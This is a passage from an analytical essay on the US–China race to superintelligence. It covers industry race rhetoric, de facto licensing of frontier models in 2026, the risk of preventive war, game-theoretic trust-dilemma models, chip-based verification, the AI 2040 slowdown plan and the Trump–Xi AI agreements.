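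Kokotajlo now argues against a merger of this kind. He told 80,000 Hours that it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI", whether a few chief executives or one president controlled it. Under the US–China deal that his team proposed in 2026, each country would regulate its own companies, which would publish their research so that others could catch up and the public could see what values they were training into their AIs. A slowdown on these terms would spread power, but it would require companies and governments to give up their secrets, which they are very unlikely to do while they think they are racing.

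### Companies and race talk

Recent events can show who gains when politicians believe in a race, though not whether ASI would destroy democracy, because nobody has it. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, traces how technology companies have used the idea of a race. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article by one of the four, presents much of the evidence.

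In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that the article cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that a California bill on safety testing would "let China take the lead on AI". When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. A political fund that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched in August 2025 raised over $100 million for candidates who support the industry.

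Companies have also used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia wants looser ones so that the world runs on American technology. This suggests that talk of a race is a good way to get Washington's attention, whatever policy one wants. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) explains that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat a regulatory choice with several reasonable answers as a question of national survival. The fictional Vice President reasons in much the same way when he says that Congress is too slow.

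Still, the evidence mostly concerns what companies said and wanted. Palantir and Scale AI won large defence contracts while warning about China, but they might have won them anyway, and Transformer accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race. Lobbying also falls far short of power that legislatures cannot check, since companies lobby legislatures because legislatures still have power.

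### Washington's hold over new models

In 2026 the executive branch gained power over AI companies. An executive order in June asked them to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order described the arrangement as voluntary. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that courts would immediately block a compulsory permit system unless it had some basis in statute.

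On 12 June the Commerce Department used existing export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal think tank, described a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of them, Claude Fable 5. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to organisations that the government had vetted. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said such limits should not become the long-term default.

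Commentators with very different politics see this as licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the government's framework voluntary "in name only". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that outsiders do not know which models it covers.

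Secret rules make favouritism hard to detect. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that a White House able to block a company's product can extract concessions from it. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspects that this had already happened, and that officials were less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic for insisting on safeguards for military uses of its AI. If that suspicion is right, the government punished a company for limiting what the armed forces could do with its AI. Katzke and Futerman think an ASI would need similar limits.

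These events show that a president can keep a powerful model from the public without a new law or publishing the rules. They are weaker evidence that racing concentrates power, because the administration acted out of concern for security, and RANE thinks the restrictions could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals. The events fit the objection that caution concentrates power at least as well as they fit Katzke and Futerman's argument. Blocking a release also didn't give the president command of the model, since Anthropic still decided how to train Fable 5 and what it would refuse to do.

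Competition may suffer in the longer term. AEI, a conservative think tank, warns that government licensing can protect established companies and shut out new ones. The United States would then have fewer companies to keep one another in check, and a future president who wanted to merge them would need to persuade fewer companies.

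## War, trust and whether the race can be avoided

A race to ASI could also end in war before anyone builds one. Katzke and Futerman treat war as the earliest of the three dangers, because a country would have to overcome its rivals' opposition before it could lose control of an ASI or misuse it. The fear of war also gives both sides a reason to stop racing, if they can trust each other enough to do so.

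### The danger of a preventive attack

An American ASI project would face a dilemma over espionage. If Chinese spies could steal its research, the United States would gain no lead. If they could not, China might attack the project to stop it. Better security could even make an attack more tempting, because a project that gathers its researchers and chips at a few guarded sites is easier to destroy.

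China would have to attack before the US built ASI, since the case for racing assumes that nobody could defeat a country that had it. Katzke and Futerman imagine China attacking data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons. China's leaders might bet that the US would not respond to a limited attack with full nuclear retaliation, and they might prefer that risk to permanent insecurity.

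Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what ASI could do, but then there would be no race. American officials might hide how close they were, but China could monitor the project's electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think its own chances of winning were good enough to keep racing instead of attacking, but that would require a race too close to leave time for safety. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because the long lead he wants for safety work would also give China the most reason to attack.

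Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that fell behind in a race to ASI regularly went to war. But people playing a game about ASI already take it seriously, and real leaders may not. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers could well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They add that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that bombing its data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless.

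The point about science fiction barely weakens an internal critique, because a government that dismissed ASI would have no reason to race either. The point about nuclear weapons is more serious, since a leader who fully understood ASI might still be too afraid of retaliation to attack. But Rendall and colleagues do not rule out a preventive war. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a state might do so again if it saw its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

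Countries could also stumble into war without planning a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues expect military AI to leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. A country that feared for its nuclear forces might fire early, even if the fear was groundless. These dangers arise as long as leaders fear that ASI might bring a decisive advantage, whether or not it would.

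### A trust dilemma

Some supporters of racing agree that a race is dangerous but think nobody can avoid it. They see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. A promise to hold back is then worthless because each side gains by breaking it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the race is instead a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. A state therefore has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts to hold back.

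They illustrate this with a table of payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The printed table fits their description only if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell. In the usual order, holding back would be the better choice in every case.)

Let *p* be the probability that the rival holds back. Holding back is worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So holding back is better when 10*p* > 1 + *p*, or *p* > 1/9. A state with these payoffs needs to be only about 11% sure that its rival will hold back, which is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

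This result depends heavily on how bad a race is. A payoff of 1 makes a mutual race almost as bad as being at a rival's mercy. Suppose instead that a mutual race is worth 5 and racing alone is worth 6. Holding back is then better only when 10*p* > 5 + *p*, so a state would have to be about 56% sure that its rival would also hold back.

In another example in their paper, the United States would need to trust China even more. The United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It therefore races, even though it is 80% sure that China would not build ASI. It would need to be more than 90% sure before it held back.

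Katzke and Futerman use this example to show how a state that puts its own survival first could rationally risk human extinction. They argue that the choice looks different once the state also considers war and the threat to its political system. If racing carried a separate 15% chance of an equally disastrous war, for example, the total risk would be about 24%, and the United States would do better to hold back. The case for a trust dilemma therefore depends partly on the war argument, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

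### Testing the payoffs

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) derives the payoffs from a model instead of choosing them. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and five quantities determine the results:

- Δ is the leader's head start in capability.
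- *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, so if *W* is 1, the winner takes everything.
- *C* is the cost of uncontrolled ASI, in units of a safe win.
- *s* is the safety level, which is the probability that the winner's ASI causes no catastrophe. It is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races, so racing carries a 15% risk. Racing against a rival that pauses works like an extra head start of 0.15.
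- σ is technological uncertainty. In practice it determines how much luck matters, because the leader's chance of winning when both states make the same choice is 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

These quantities determine which of four "worlds" the two states are in. In Safe Harmony, both states pause, and in Preemption, both race. In Trust, they may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do. In Subversion, the leader pauses while the other state races to overtake it.

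Suppose the rivals are equal (Δ = 0), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and σ is 0.1. A state that races while its rival pauses raises its own chance of winning from 50% to about 82%. Allowing for the 15% risk gives these results:

| State's choice | Rival's choice | Chance that the state wins safely | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Pause | 50% | 0% |
| Race | Pause | 69.5% | 12.3% |
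| Pause | Race | 18.2% | 12.3% |
| Race | Race | 42.5% | 15% |

If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win by 19.5 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 12.3 points, so racing is the better choice unless *C* is above about 1.59. If the rival races, pausing lowers a state's chance of a safe win by about 24 points but lowers the chance of catastrophe by less than 3 points, because the rival will probably win and bring the danger anyway. Pausing alone is therefore the better choice only if *C* is above about 8.86. This means a race is the only stable outcome when *C* is below 1.59. Between 1.59 and 8.86, the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause, and above 8.86 both states pause.

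With *W* at 1, a safe loss is worth 0, so *C* measures how much worse a catastrophe is than defeat. A state that thought the two equally bad, as the United States does in Katzke and Futerman's example, would have a *C* of 0 and would race. A promise to share the benefits of ASI could help if the rival believed it, because lowering *W* to 0.7 reduces the thresholds to about 0.81 and 5.91. More luck in the race also lowers the thresholds, to 0.76 and 2.16 when σ is 0.2.

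If one state is well ahead, trust may not be enough to avoid a race. With a lead of 0.2 and the original values of *W* and σ, once *C* is above 1.35 the leader pauses whatever its rival does, but the rival keeps racing until *C* reaches 3.56. Between those values, the leader gives its rival a chance to catch up by pausing.

Even if both states "pause" in this model, one of them still wins with a safe ASI, so the model compares a careful race with a reckless one. Katzke and Futerman mean something different by holding back. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) models a real halt, in which nobody builds ASI and both sides get 0. If winning is worth *V* and doom is worth −*D*, a state does worse by breaking the halt when the probability of doom is above *V*/(*V* + *D*). If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%. It would be even lower for a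 state that wanted only to survive, because such a state would gain little from winning compared with a world without ASI. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose to the rival, but that still affects how much trust a state needs before it holds back.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar model but reaches a less hopeful conclusion. In the model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI, and each chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower one still has a chance *x* of finishing first. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by *c*.

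A country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) on average by accelerating against a slower rival. If this gain is more than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game, which works like a trust dilemma. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so cooperation can be stable if *c* is above 2. Despite the report's title, its model allows for either game. Abraham and colleagues expect countries to keep accelerating until they share an understanding of the risks and have ways to coordinate.

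When AGI takes many rounds to arrive, each country can punish cheating by accelerating from then on. Cooperation is therefore easier while AGI is far off and steady development brings large benefits, and harder as AGI gets closer. In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) also finds that cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment could create conditions for cooperation.

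Which game the United States and China are in depends on what their leaders believe, so it cannot be determined from these models. In a May 2025 interview with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, Vice President J. D. Vance worried that China would not pause if the United States did. That worry fits a trust dilemma as well as a prisoner's dilemma. A better sign of a prisoner's dilemma would be a government that wanted to race even if it were sure that China had stopped.

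Roussel and colleagues think governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would raise *C*. They point to public letters, polls and the AI safety institutes that governments began setting up in 2023. But much of their evidence about Washington comes from the Biden administration, and the officials now in charge talk more about the danger of losing to China.

### Checking that a rival has stopped

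States in a trust dilemma need a way to check on each other. Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections must reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing military secrets. Such inspections are easiest when a weapon looks different from civilian technology and the economy does not depend on it. AI in general meets neither condition, but Katzke and Futerman think an ASI project would meet both. It would need the largest data centres, which satellites can see, and a country could keep them separate from the computers that run its military AI. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could provide further checks.

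They are probably too optimistic about how different an ASI project would look. A satellite can show that a large data centre exists, but not whether it is training a superintelligence or serving customers. Finding out requires some access to the chips or the people using them, which raises the problem of secrets again. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, still describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, because frontier AI requires it. Governments could control where chips go or have manufacturers build monitoring features into them.

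Katzke and Futerman concede that verifying compliance would be harder if developers could train an ASI across many smaller sites, or if better algorithms greatly reduced the computing power needed. Rendall and colleagues expect algorithms to improve so much in the long run that people could build ASI on widely available hardware. An agreement based on counting chips would therefore work only for a limited time.

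Katzke and Futerman doubt that an agreement would need harsh enforcement, such as airstrikes on secret data centres. They think fear of the conflict that a new race would cause may be enough to deter cheating. If Rendall and colleagues are right that nuclear powers would hesitate to attack each other over AI, racing is less likely to start a war, but a country that cheats also has less to fear.

### The slowdown in *AI 2040*

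The most detailed proposal for a US–China deal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. It is a recommendation written as a story in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of it, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

The story assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries cheat whenever they would benefit. An American president proposes joint regulation, and China agrees because it shares many of the same fears and would prefer an enforced tie to losing the race. This motive is plausible, but America's lead also gives it a reason to refuse, as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

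The two countries would begin with the supply of new chips, which is fairly easy to control because only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them. Inspectors from both sides would check that new chips go only to licensed customers. The governments would then trace existing chips through sales records and look for data centres large enough to need whole power plants. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. These would go to licensed data centres, where each country could send auditors to inspect the other's work. The monitoring equipment would take one or two years to get ready.

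The plan assumes that China hides the other 1.5% and uses it to build the most dangerous military AI it can. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason the deal has a time limit. The plan also allows for treaties failing, as the New START nuclear treaty did when it expired in 2026, and for better chips and algorithms making secret projects easier.

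For these reasons the two countries slow down instead of stopping. They raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as capable as the most brilliant people. They keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to work on alignment. According to 80,000 Hours, the economy would still roughly double every year.

The argument here depends heavily on the estimate for hidden chips, which is hard to test. A secret project could also learn from the research that the plan requires companies to publish. Inspectors would have to decide whether missing chips were an accounting error or a sign of cheating, and two suspicious governments might disagree. Starting late would make all this harder. *Additional research for Plan A*, an online discussion of the proposal, warns that secret projects would be much more worrying if the deal began deep into an intelligence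 explosion. In the scenario, the president acts in the late 2020s, and OpenAI has already announced an automated research intern.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

The two governments have taken only small steps so far. After a three-day summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. These measures could help prevent the accidental conflicts that worry Rendall and colleagues, but they do not limit what either country builds.

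Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The next day Treasury Secretary Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

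More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how this agreement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). It is unclear, for example, whether a cyberattack or a single drone strike would count as "major". Katzke and Futerman regard even a public promise as a fairly weak commitment, because a state that breaks it mainly risks its credibility. A promise this vague is even weaker, because each side can deny having broken it.

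The agreement does not address the race itself. Bessent said competition between the two countries would not affect the agreement, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

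Bessent also said that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips because it was trying to develop its own. If it succeeds, sales records from Nvidia and other foreign suppliers will show less of China's computing power, and verifying a slowdown will depend more on whether China lets inspectors into its chip factories.
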